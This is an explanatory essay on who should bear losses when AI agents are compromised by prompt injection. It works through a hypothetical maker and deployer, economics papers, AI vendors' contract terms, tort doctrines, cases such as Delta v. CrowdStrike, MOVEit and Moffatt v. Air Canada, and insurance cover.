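Making a company pay for a loss compensates whoever suffered it and gives the company a reason to prevent the next one. But it prevents losses only if the company can reduce the risk. Drift customers, for instance, could not improve how the vendor stored their tokens, however much a theft would cost them.

Economists who study accidents use the term "bilateral care" when two parties can each reduce a risk. A driver can slow down to make a collision with a cyclist less likely, and the cyclist can wear a helmet to make an injury less serious. With an agent, the maker can lower the probability of a compromise and the deployer can lower the loss from one. A good liability rule gives both of them a reason to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

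### One maker and one deployer

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A maker sells a connector, and a retailer deploys it. Without precautions, the chance of a compromise is 10% a year, and each compromise costs $1 million. The maker can spend $10,000 a year on care, such as better testing, which cuts the chance to 4%. The retailer can spend $15,000 a year on containment, such as narrower credentials, which cuts the loss per compromise to $300,000.

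The total cost is what the two companies spend plus the expected loss:

- If neither acts, it is 10% × 1,000 = 100.
- If only the maker acts, it is 10 + 4% × 1,000 = 50.
- If only the deployer acts, it is 15 + 10% × 300 = 45.
- If both act, it is 10 + 15 + 4% × 300 = 37.

The total cost is lowest when both the maker and the deployer take precautions, but each precaution saves less once the other is in place. The maker's care reduces expected losses by 60 if the deployer does nothing, but by only 18 if the deployer has contained the agent. Containment reduces them by 70 without the maker's care and by 28 with it. The savings of 18 and 28 still exceed the cost of the precautions, but if the parties split the loss, one party's share of the saving can be less than what its precaution costs.

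### The same two companies under different rules

If the maker pays for every loss, the deployer has no reason to spend 15 on containment, because it would get nothing back. The maker's costs are 100 without care and 50 with it, so it takes care. The two parties' total cost is then 50.

If the deployer pays every loss, the maker has no reason to spend 10. The deployer contains the agent, because doing so cuts the total cost from 100 to 45.

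Splitting every loss equally doesn't give both companies reason to act. If the deployer contains, the maker's cost is 10 + 6 = 16 with care and 15 without, so it skips the care. If the deployer doesn't contain, the maker's cost is 10 + 20 = 30 with care and 50 without, so it takes care. If the maker takes care, the deployer's cost is 15 + 6 = 21 with containment and 20 without, so it doesn't contain. If the maker doesn't take care, the deployer's cost is 15 + 15 = 30 with containment and 50 without, so it contains. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, only the maker acts and the total cost is 50. In the other, only the deployer acts and the total cost is 45.

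No percentage split of the loss would give both the maker reason to take care and the deployer reason to contain the agent, because the shares they would need to bear add up to more than 100%. If the agent is contained, the maker's care costs 10 and reduces the loss by 18, so the maker must bear at least 56% of the loss to have reason to take care. If the maker takes care, containment costs 15 and reduces the loss by 28, so the deployer must bear at least 54% to have reason to contain the agent.

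Under a basic negligence rule, the maker pays only if it failed to take care. It would expect to pay at least 30 if it were careless, so it spends 10 on care. The deployer then bears the remaining losses. It contains the agent because its expected cost is 15 + 12 = 27 with containment and 40 without. Both parties act, and the total cost is 37.

Charging the maker for what a well-contained deployment would have lost also gives both parties reason to take precautions. In the earlier case of two retailers with the same faulty connector, that amount was $20,000 each. Here it is 300 for every compromise, whatever the deployer does. Care costs the maker 10 and leaves an expected liability of 12. The total of 22 is less than the expected liability of 30 without care, so the maker takes care. A deployer that doesn't contain the agent pays the remaining 700 of the loss from a compromise, an expected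 4% × 700 = 28. Containment costs 15, so the deployer contains the agent.

| Rule | Who acts | Maker's cost | Deployer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays every loss | Maker | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Deployer pays every loss | Deployer | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Equal split, if the maker acts | Maker | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal split, if the deployer acts | Deployer | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Maker pays only if it failed to take care | Both | 10 | 27 | 37 |
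| Maker pays what a well-contained deployment would have lost | Both | 22 | 15 | 37 |

### What a court has to see

The negligence result depends most on whether a court can tell if the maker took care. It also requires that the court set the standard of care correctly, that both companies know the figures, and that each can pay what it owes.

The rule still works if courts sometimes fail to recognise carelessness. When the deployer has contained the agent, a careless maker expects to pay 30 if courts always recognise carelessness. Care costs the maker 10, so it will take care as long as courts recognise carelessness more than one time in three. If they recognise it only three times in ten, the maker expects to pay 9 for being careless, so it doesn't take care. The total cost then rises to 45, the same as if the deployer paid for everything.

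Courts could easily do better than one in three on some flaws in agents, such as a password written into a connector's code, which an expert can find. Without a standard test, it is much harder to judge whether a model provider did enough to train its model against prompt injection. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, argues that the best liability rule for medical AI depends on what a court can see in the record, and that developers can design that record. Makers of agents also decide much of what their logs capture, so a maker could log what helps its defence and leave out other records.

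If the maker is liable for the loss a well-contained deployment would have suffered, the court has to judge how much access the task required rather than how careful the maker was. Both are hard to judge, but a court can usually establish the agent's permissions on the day of the attack more easily than the quality of a model's training. The drawback is that a maker pays even when it did everything reasonable.

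Both rules fail if the maker can't pay. A maker with $90,000 in assets can't cover a $300,000 loss. Its expected cost from carelessness is 10% × $90,000 = $9,000, so it saves money by skipping care that costs $10,000.

### Lam on preventing attacks and finding bugs

Full liability can also distort how a maker divides its security spending. Lam (2016), in *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, models a software provider that invests in both attack prevention, which makes a successful attack less likely, and damage control, which means finding bugs before hackers do. Damage control in this sense is the provider's work, unlike containment, which is the deployer's. When the provider finds a bug, it tells its users, who can then take precautions such as installing a patch. Expert users take a precaution if it costs less than the damage it prevents, while laymen never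 take one.

Lam finds that a provider that pays for all its users' damage spends too much on finding bugs and too little on preventing attacks. Its liability covers the users' damage but not the time and money they spend on precautions. Each bug it discloses lets users take precautions that reduce the damages it owes, at their own expense. Finding bugs is therefore worth more to the provider than to society. Because finding bugs later partly substitutes for preventing attacks, the provider releases a less secure product and relies on repairs.

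In a hypothetical case, a provider spends $50,000 on a search that finds a bug, and users spend $60,000 on patching it, which avoids $100,000 of damage. Under full liability, the provider would owe users for that damage, so it saves $100,000 by spending $50,000. But the provider and its users together spend $110,000 to avoid $100,000 of damage.

Lam's remedy combines a minimum standard with partial liability. The standard governs attack prevention, which a regulator can check by testing products for known vulnerabilities before release. A regulator can't easily monitor the search for unknown bugs, so liability has to guide that. The provider should bear this share of users' damage:

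1 − (average cost of precautions ÷ damage they prevent)

The average covers only users who take precautions. In the example, the share is 1 − 60/100 = 40%. The search would then save the provider only $40,000, so the provider wouldn't spend $50,000 on it. If precautions cost users nothing, the share is 100%, and full liability works even without a standard.

Lam notes that the main result also holds if users take precautions in advance and bear the cost, so the reasoning applies to narrow credentials too. A connector vendor that pays for leaks but not for its customers' engineering time benefits whenever a customer narrows a credential, even if the work costs more than the leak it prevents.

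Lam's result differs from Brown's 1973 finding that full liability leads both parties to take the right amount of care if the injurer is excused whenever the victim was negligent. Brown's rule would also bring the total to 37 in the connector example, where each company has only one precaution to choose, but Lam's provider has two and can move money between them. Lam assumes that everyone, including the courts, can observe all the investments, so hidden carelessness doesn't cause the problem. Lam's model covers only one provider and its users, and it leaves out prices.

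### Paying for losses or paying for patches

A maker could instead pay towards the precautions its users take. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares this policy with requiring the maker to pay for users' losses and with setting a minimum security standard. Its model includes zero-day attacks, in which hackers exploit a flaw before the maker has released a patch, and the danger that users who don't patch pose to other users.

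When the vendor has time to invest in a more secure product, the best policy depends on how often zero-day attacks occur and how much patching costs.

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for users' losses | Can improve security investment and the overall outcome | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for users' patching | Paying the full cost can be the best version of this policy | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
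| Minimum security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than paying part of the patching cost, unless patching is expensive |

August and Tunca explain the weak results for loss liability in a short summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*. A vendor that must pay for losses tends to limit its exposure by pricing the software so that fewer people use it. Even when the vendor invests more in security, the value lost through reduced use often outweighs the benefit. August and Tunca therefore advise against loss liability where one user's security depends on another's.

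The summary also suggests a price discount for customers who keep to a patching schedule, because a vendor can verify that they do. An agent platform could offer a similar discount for narrow permissions, since it can often see which connectors a customer has switched on. In the connector example, suppose the maker pays every loss and offers the deployer a discount of 20 for containing the agent. Containment costs the deployer 15, so it gains 5. The maker's expected losses fall by 28, from 40 to 12, so it gains 8 after the discount. The total falls from 50 to 37 with no change to the liability rule.

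*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that decides how often to release patches and a firm that decides how often to install them. Their combined cost is lowest when the two cycles match, but the cycles may not match if each company follows its own interest. In the model, sharing the cost of patching can bring the cycles together. Liability for damage can't do this alone, and it produces the best outcome only if the cycles already match.

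### When buyers can see the maker's care, and when they can't

Companies that contract with each other can use the price to undo or improve on a liability rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. At first only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

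When Tsoy then moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. This result assumes that the provider and each firm can negotiate the fee and the firm's safety spending together, which customers on standard terms can't do. Adding new liability makes safety more valuable but also makes AI less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

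The provider may still spend too little, because it can recover in fees only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose safety training costs 100 and saves each of ten firms 18, or 180 in total. If the provider can recover half of that in fees, it would receive only 90, so it doesn't do the training, although the firms would collectively gain by paying for it. Tsoy deals with everyday errors, not catastrophes, so the results are a poor guide to a leak that could bankrupt a company.

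Buyers will pay for safety only if they can recognise it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a developer that can improve its system's accuracy without others seeing it do so, and a professional, such as an engineer, who relies on the system for decisions that could harm others. The professional can pay to check the output, but a check may miss an error.

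If only the professional is liable, they check the output and weigh the risk efficiently, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the professional often checks too little and takes too many risks. Developer liability can also make a professional with a reputation to protect too cautious. They may refuse to use the system because they know they would have too little reason to check its output.

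If everyone could observe the system's accuracy, making the professional liable would lead both parties to act efficiently. The same is true of the connector. A deployer that has contained its agent would pay up to 18 for care that costs the maker 10, but only if the deployer could verify that the maker had taken that care. Independent tests of agents' resistance to prompt injection would therefore help the market even if liability law didn't change.

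De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer liable if the professional checked the output, and the professional liable otherwise. This preserves some of the developer's reason to invest, but it can lead professionals to check only to escape liability. With agents, a click on an approval prompt would be easy to prove in court but would be weak evidence that anyone had read the request.

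The best rule in this model changes as AI improves. While systems are only moderately reliable, making the professional liable can be worthwhile because it ensures that someone checks the output. Once systems are reliable enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement. This result applies to honest mistakes, though, and an agent that rarely errs on ordinary emails may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps rewriting a hostile one.

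### Attackers, autonomy and weak rules

In the connector example, the chance of an attack doesn't depend on how attackers respond to the companies' precautions. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. Higher liability makes the bank search harder, but the attacker expects repairs and hurries. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so partial liability may be better than full liability. If the bank gets access to a powerful AI model before the attacker does, higher liability makes more sense, because the bank can find and repair flaws while the attacker still lacks access.

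The maker of an agent can affect the size of the loss from a compromise as well as its probability, for example by encouraging customers to drop approval steps. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study semi-autonomous products such as self-driving cars, where the maker decides how much the product does on its own. They find that holding makers liable for more than the actual harm can discourage excessive autonomy and improve the overall outcome, even if it reduces research. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that chooses how many situations the AI handles without a person, and ask how it should share liability with the operator.

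Researchers disagree about what happens if the law sets minimum safety requirements only for companies that adapt a model to particular uses. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak requirements of this kind can make the final product less safe. The model's creator probably does less safety work because the companies downstream must bring the product up to the minimum, even if that minimum is below the level of safety the market had provided. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues represent costs, competition and bargaining. Neither theoretical model was tested against real companies' behaviour, so the backfiring effect is a possibility for legislators to guard against.

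Zhang and Xu model agents that act inside a user's account. They find that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when the platform or other people bear some of the harm. Their certification scheme would give the provider a reason to take care before anyone suffered a loss, even without the threat of a lawsuit, because platforms could refuse uncertified agents.

### Longer chains, third parties and flaws without a patch

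Lam explicitly leaves out cases with more than two parties, but most agents involve several makers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that can't be held liable will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Its example is a human supervisor who can be held liable for approving the final step, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error cannot.

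Splitting losses equally isn't a remedy, because the more companies share a loss, the less each gains from preventing it. If a third company joined the connector's maker and deployer in splitting each loss, the maker would bear only a third. With the agent contained, taking care would save the maker 18 ÷ 3 = 6, well below the 10 that care costs. A negligence rule can avoid this problem, but only if a court can determine what care each company should have taken.

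The connector example assumes that the deployer bears any loss the maker doesn't. If the loss instead falls on customers who can't recover it from the deployer, the negligence rule still gives the maker reason to take care, but the deployer's only reason to contain the agent is to protect its reputation. The total rises from 37 to 50, of which the customers bear 40. De Chiara and colleagues, who include harm to third parties, find that if neither company is liable, the developer doesn't invest and only the professional's concern for reputation limits the risk.

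Free software doesn't fit economic models in which makers recover their costs through higher prices. Volunteers who give their software away can't recover costs that way, and they usually can't pay for a large loss. Tsoy briefly considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Having such a model available gives firms a better bargaining position with the paid provider but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. If firms use the free model instead, total safety investment is generally lower, because they no longer benefit from a provider's spending. That supports the case for funding security work on free components directly instead of making their maintainers liable.

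Patching payments have no obvious use when a flaw has no patch. If the connector's maker could do nothing to reduce the 10% chance of compromise, the lowest possible total would be 45, reached when the deployer contains the agent. Making the maker pay every loss would raise the total to 100, because the maker couldn't prevent the loss and the deployer would have no reason to. Making the deployer pay every loss is the worse rule if the connector offers only full access or none. The deployer then can't contain the agent without giving it up, so the total is 100, compared with 50 if the maker pays.

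Prompt injection falls between these cases, because makers can reduce it but not eliminate it. Makers can also affect the cost of containment. If a badly designed connector raised that cost from 15 to 30, containment would cost more than the 28 it saves once the maker has taken care. A negligence rule would give the vendor no reason to improve the design unless the court counted precise permissions as part of the required care. The vendor would have a reason if it were liable for the whole loss whenever its product offered no practical way to narrow access.

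## What contracts and courts do with the loss today

When a product fails inside another company's agent, the contract between the two companies usually decides who pays. A maker that would owe damages for negligence can ask its customers to give up most of the claim in advance, and customers on standard terms have little choice but to agree. Courts matter more to people outside the contract, such as the retailer's customers, and to the few businesses whose losses are large enough to justify challenging the contract's limits in court.

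### Standard terms for models and agents

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. The clause makes no exception for activity an attacker caused, so it appears to cover what a hijacked agent does. The customer must also judge when a person should review the model's output, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that other companies supply through its service.

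OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has similar terms. OpenAI replaced it with a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the new version in its *OpenAI Business Terms*. The machine-written summary there gives the same cap.

| Term | Anthropic, commercial terms | OpenAI, business agreement of May 2025 |
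|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
| Losses neither side owes | Indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, unless an exception such as gross negligence applies |
| Most that either side owes | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
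| Outsiders' claims the provider covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Outsiders' claims the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its content, its applications, or use that breaks the agreement |

The last two rows are indemnities, which are promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. If the people whose records leaked sued the model provider, their claim would relate to data that the retailer's agent had fed to the model. The provider could use the customer's indemnity to ask the retailer to defend the case and pay any judgment. Under both contracts, the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the retailer might owe millions even though its own claim is limited to a year's fees. Anthropic's terms excuse the customer to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's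 own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but negligence isn't on that list.

OpenAI's agreement makes one concession on security: if OpenAI fails to maintain the security measures it promised, the customer can also claim indirect losses, up to the cap. That would help after a break-in at OpenAI, but probably not in the retailer's case, where the agent followed a hostile email while OpenAI's own systems worked normally.

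The terms for finished agents are blunter about making the user responsible. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can send messages and make purchases on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their Dots do, because users decide what access, authority and instructions to give them. Users must also set limits, review what the agent does and watch their accounts for mistaken payments. They connect other companies' apps at their own risk. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise make the user responsible for all "Actions".

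Connector developers also have duties, but they owe them to the platform. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* make developers responsible for the security of their connectors and require them to report vulnerabilities. A user whose data leaked through a faulty connector would still need a separate claim against the developer.

### What a cap leaves of a $5 million loss

Suppose the retailer pays its model provider $2,000 a month. After the leak of all 500,000 records, it proves that the provider broke the contract and that the whole $5 million was direct loss. Under a 12-month cap it would recover at most

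12 × $2,000 = $24,000, or 0.48% of the loss.

Larger customers sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. A cap of five times the annual fees would be $120,000, still only 2.4% of the loss. The standard cap would cover the loss only if the retailer spent $5 million a year on the model. New products can carry an even lower limit, and makers often release agent features as previews. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

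Tying the cap to fees is defensible, since a provider can't price risks that depend on what each customer has connected. But the cap also weakens the provider's reason to take care. In the earlier example of a connector's maker, $10,000 of testing cut the yearly chance of a compromise from 10% to 4%. With a $24,000 cap, that testing cuts what the maker expects to owe each customer from $2,400 a year to $960, a saving of $1,440. The testing isn't worth its cost for one customer, but it protects every customer, and with seven it would save the maker $10,080. A provider with thousands of business customers therefore still has a financial reason to fix flaws that courts can recognise, even though no single customer can recover much.

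### Who controls whether the agent keeps to its permissions

*Agentic AI*, a February 2026 analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, finds a contradiction in many technology agreements. The supplier controls "to a large degree" whether an agent keeps to the permissions its customer has set, yet the customer bears the compliance consequences if the agent breaks the law. The customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly.

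The criticism is strongest when an agent or its platform violates a limit. If the retailer restricted payments to approved suppliers and the platform paid someone else anyway, the retailer did its part. The criticism is weaker for the credential that gave access to every record, because the agent stayed within permissions that were too broad.

To prove which of these happened, a customer needs evidence that the supplier may hold. Clifford Chance warns that older contracts often give customers no right to see an agent's logs, suspend it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation. These contracts also exclude the losses agents tend to cause, such as lost revenue, regulatory fines and deleted databases.

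*Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement*, by the law firm Bristows, recommends settling who answers when an agent acts within its technical permissions but outside the scope the customer intended. OpenAI gives an example of this, an invoice agent that renews a subscription, and the standard terms leave the cost with the customer. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) describes contracts as moving towards those for outsourced business services, with promised results, audit rights and broader indemnities. An outsourcing firm that processes invoices is responsible for processing them properly, whereas a software seller is usually responsible only for supplying the software.

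These firms earn fees from negotiating contracts, and better terms mostly go to customers that spend heavily. Clifford Chance accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate. It advises customers with weak contracts to keep agents away from sensitive systems and irreversible actions, which would reduce the losses they can't pass on.

### Claims by people outside the contract

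The retailer's customers never agreed to the model provider's cap, so it doesn't bind them. They would sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, most likely for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises.

Outsiders rarely know how a company protected their data. FMG Law describes a suit by patients of a Georgia medical practice after some of their details appeared for sale online. The trial court dismissed the suit, but the state's Court of Appeals held that patients may rely on allegations made "on information and belief", as long as these assert specific facts. Without such a rule, many victims would lose before they could ask to see the company's logs.

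Judges in common-law countries, where much of the law comes from past decisions, have developed several doctrines for separating a mistake from its consequences. These doctrines mostly haven't been tested on AI agents, but the parties in the retailer's case could argue over each one.

### A crime that a careful company would expect

A company may argue that a criminal, rather than its own carelessness, caused the harm. Courts in older cases often accepted this argument when the crime was deliberate. Under the modern American rule, the crime is no excuse if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, as when a locksmith fits a faulty lock and a burglar gets in.

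The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied this reasoning to data in 2018, in *Dittman v. UPMC*. Thieves had stolen the personal and tax details of about 62,000 employees of a hospital group. The court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. It also held that the theft did not excuse the employer, because the theft was foreseeable.

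A hostile email is foreseeable to everyone who supplied or deployed the retailer's agent. Model providers publish warnings about such emails, so it would be hard for them to claim they didn't foresee one. Courts generally require a company to foresee the kind of harm and not its full extent, which weakens any argument by a provider that it could not have foreseen a database of 500,000 records. A leak of personal data is a predictable kind of harm from an agent that answers customers' email. The provider would have a better argument if the retailer had connected the agent to something unusual, such as the controls of a warehouse crane.

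Foreseeability therefore does little to separate responsibility for the flaw from responsibility for the blast radius. It could bring both the provider and the retailer into the case, and the court would then need another rule to divide the loss between them.

### Fault on both sides

Comparative fault lets a court reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the blame. Some American states allow a claimant who was mostly at fault to recover the remainder, while others bar the claim once the claimant's share reaches or passes half.

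Suppose the retailer sues the connector's vendor in tort for the full $5 million, and no contract limits the claim.

| Retailer's share of fault | No bar | Barred at 50% or more | Barred above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 50% | $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 |
| 60% | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A retailer that gave an agent access to 500,000 records to answer one complaint risks being assigned more than half of the fault, which makes broad access more dangerous in some states than in others. A small change in how the jury views the credential could cost the retailer millions.

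The retailer's customers weren't at fault, so their claims wouldn't shrink that way. But they could still lose money if a company went bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full loss from any company at fault, which can then seek the others' shares from them. Many states have restricted that rule. If each company owes only its own share, a vendor found 40% at fault would pay $400 of a customer's $1,000 loss, and the customer couldn't collect the other $600 from a retailer with no money.

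### Makers of component parts

Under the component parts doctrine, which comes from product liability, the maker of a sound component isn't liable merely because another company built it into a dangerous product. The maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and that integration made the product dangerous.

Language models, agent frameworks and connectors all look like components, so the doctrine would seem to protect their makers from liability for a retailer's poor choice of credential, provided the component itself was sound. A model provider would lose this protection if a court treated susceptibility to prompt injection as a defect, but would keep it if the court treated the susceptibility as a known property of all such models, unless the provider's engineers had helped design the retailer's agent. The doctrine wouldn't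 protect a company that runs an agent and rents it out, because that company sells the finished product.

One American court has considered the doctrine for AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component part, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the product. The parties later agreed to settle, so the allegations never went to trial. The case also concerned a death, and courts have been more willing to apply product liability to physical harm than to financial loss.

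### Loss that is only financial

Under the economic loss rule, a claimant usually can't recover purely financial loss in tort. If a connector fails and costs the retailer money without injuring anyone or damaging other property, the retailer must rely on its contract, where the $24,000 cap applies. The rule exists because two businesses can agree a price for the risk, and a tort claim would undo their bargain.

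That reasoning is weaker for the retailer's customers, who made no agreement with the vendor. Their losses are still mostly financial, such as money taken by fraudsters or time spent replacing cards, and states disagree about whether they can sue. The Pennsylvania court let the hospital employees sue because their employer's duty to protect their data existed apart from any contract. In the Capital One case, Amazon and the bank raised this issue under Virginia law, but the parties settled before it was resolved.

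Deleted data is harder to classify. If a court treats a company's database as property, an agent that destroys it has caused more than financial loss, and the rule may not apply. If data isn't property, a company in PocketOS's position can rely only on its contracts.

### Delta and the update that crashed its computers

A dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike raises several of these issues, although no attacker was involved. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October and has estimated its losses at about $500 million.

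Delta's complaint is partly about access. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, and without releasing it in stages. If Delta is right, CrowdStrike used access that Delta had never granted, and would answer for part of the blast radius as well as for the flaw.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue. Gross negligence is a failure of care well beyond an ordinary mistake. Delta had alleged that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge as finding this allegation sufficient under the "indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss". The judge assumed Delta's allegations were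 true without deciding whether they were.

Press reports differ on whether the judge dismissed the whole fraud claim. The Star reports that a narrowed version concerning a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the claims the judge dismissed, along with product liability and deceptive business practices. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the parties were still exchanging evidence.

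The parties also dispute why Delta took so long to recover. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and did not return to normal until 25 July, later than other large airlines. CrowdStrike blames Delta's ageing technology and its response to the outage, and says Delta turned down help. Delta blames its heavy dependence on the systems that crashed. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that US officials have ended their investigation into Delta's disruption.

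The other airlines resemble the retailer that limited what its credential could access, because they were hit by the same flaw and lost less. Their smaller losses give a court some evidence of what a better-prepared company would have lost. The comparison is imperfect because the airlines did not all run the same systems or depend on them equally. If a jury found Delta 50% or more responsible for its losses, Georgia's comparative fault rule could bar its negligence claim entirely. Delta also had a duty to limit its losses once the outage had begun. A retailer whose customer records had been emailed out would have far less chance to do that, because the email can't be recalled.

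The contract may matter more than any of this, because it can cap damages. In a statement quoted by The Star, CrowdStrike's lawyer was confident that the judge would reject Delta's case or limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be only 1.8% of $500 million. Gross negligence is therefore a valuable claim for Delta, because contracts often exempt it from the cap and courts often refuse to enforce a cap against it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement includes that exemption, but Anthropic's commercial terms don't, so an Anthropic customer would have to rely on whatever limits the governing law places on caps.

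Passengers had less success. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims related to airline services. Their appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. The ruling wouldn't stop a retailer's customers from suing, since that law covers only airlines.

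CrowdStrike has so far reported about $196 million in expenses related to the incident, after expected insurance payments. This total combines its annual figures with a later quarterly figure and includes its own legal and professional costs. It is about 2% of the estimated $10 billion in losses worldwide. The company's settlement offers to customers were too small to materially affect its accounts, and its insurers cover them in full.

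### One flaw at thousands of organisations

The MOVEit litigation arose from an attack, and it puts the software's maker and its deployers in the same case. MOVEit is a Progress Software program that organisations use to send large files. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to steal files from organisations around the world. The security firm Emsisoft later counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people.

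Many victims had never heard of MOVEit. A pension fund might have sent its members' details to a contractor, which stored them on a MOVEit server. A member could blame Progress for the flaw, the contractor for how it ran the server, and the fund for its choice of contractor. A similar chain forms when a company hires a firm whose agent uses somebody else's connector.

Victims sued Progress and many of the organisations, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to one judge in Massachusetts. In December 2024 the judge ruled that most of the plaintiffs had alleged enough harm to sue. In July 2025, ruling on motions to dismiss from Progress and a group of test defendants, the judge dismissed some claims but let central negligence claims continue against both Progress and organisations that had held the data. Both were again rulings on allegations, and neither decided whether anyone had been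 careless or how to divide the loss.

The case against the maker is stronger than it would be for prompt injection, because programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection. The organisations' part is closer to the retailer's. A transfer server needs a file only until the recipient has collected it, so an organisation that left years of old files there increased its own blast radius. As with the two retailers, the question is how much of that added loss the maker should answer for when its flaw let the thieves in, but this case involves thousands of deployers.

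### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a deployer's duty to its own customer is about a chatbot's wrong answer, with no hacker involved and only a small sum at stake. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

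In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that claim. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

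Courts usually bar claims for purely financial loss, but Moffatt's succeeded because it was for negligent misrepresentation, which is an exception. The exception would help a customer who relied on a false promise from a hijacked agent. It would be less help to someone whose records the agent sent to a stranger, because that person didn't rely on anything the agent wrote.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot's supplier wasn't a party, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from anyone. For the retailer, the decision supports the narrow point that a deployer can't avoid its own customers' claims by treating its agent as a separate party.

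### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers wrote most general liability policies before agents existed, and many still don't mention AI. Since January 2026, new standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, has let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some management and professional policies that would apply to almost any use of AI by the policyholder.

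A leak like the retailer's fits better under a cyber policy, but the wording matters there too. If the policy covers "unauthorised access", the insurer may dispute the claim because the agent read the records with a valid credential from the retailer. Some insurers have tried to remove the doubt. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer, began offering wording that expressly includes security failures caused by AI. Munich Re sells cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy for similar failures with insurers at Lloyd's of London.

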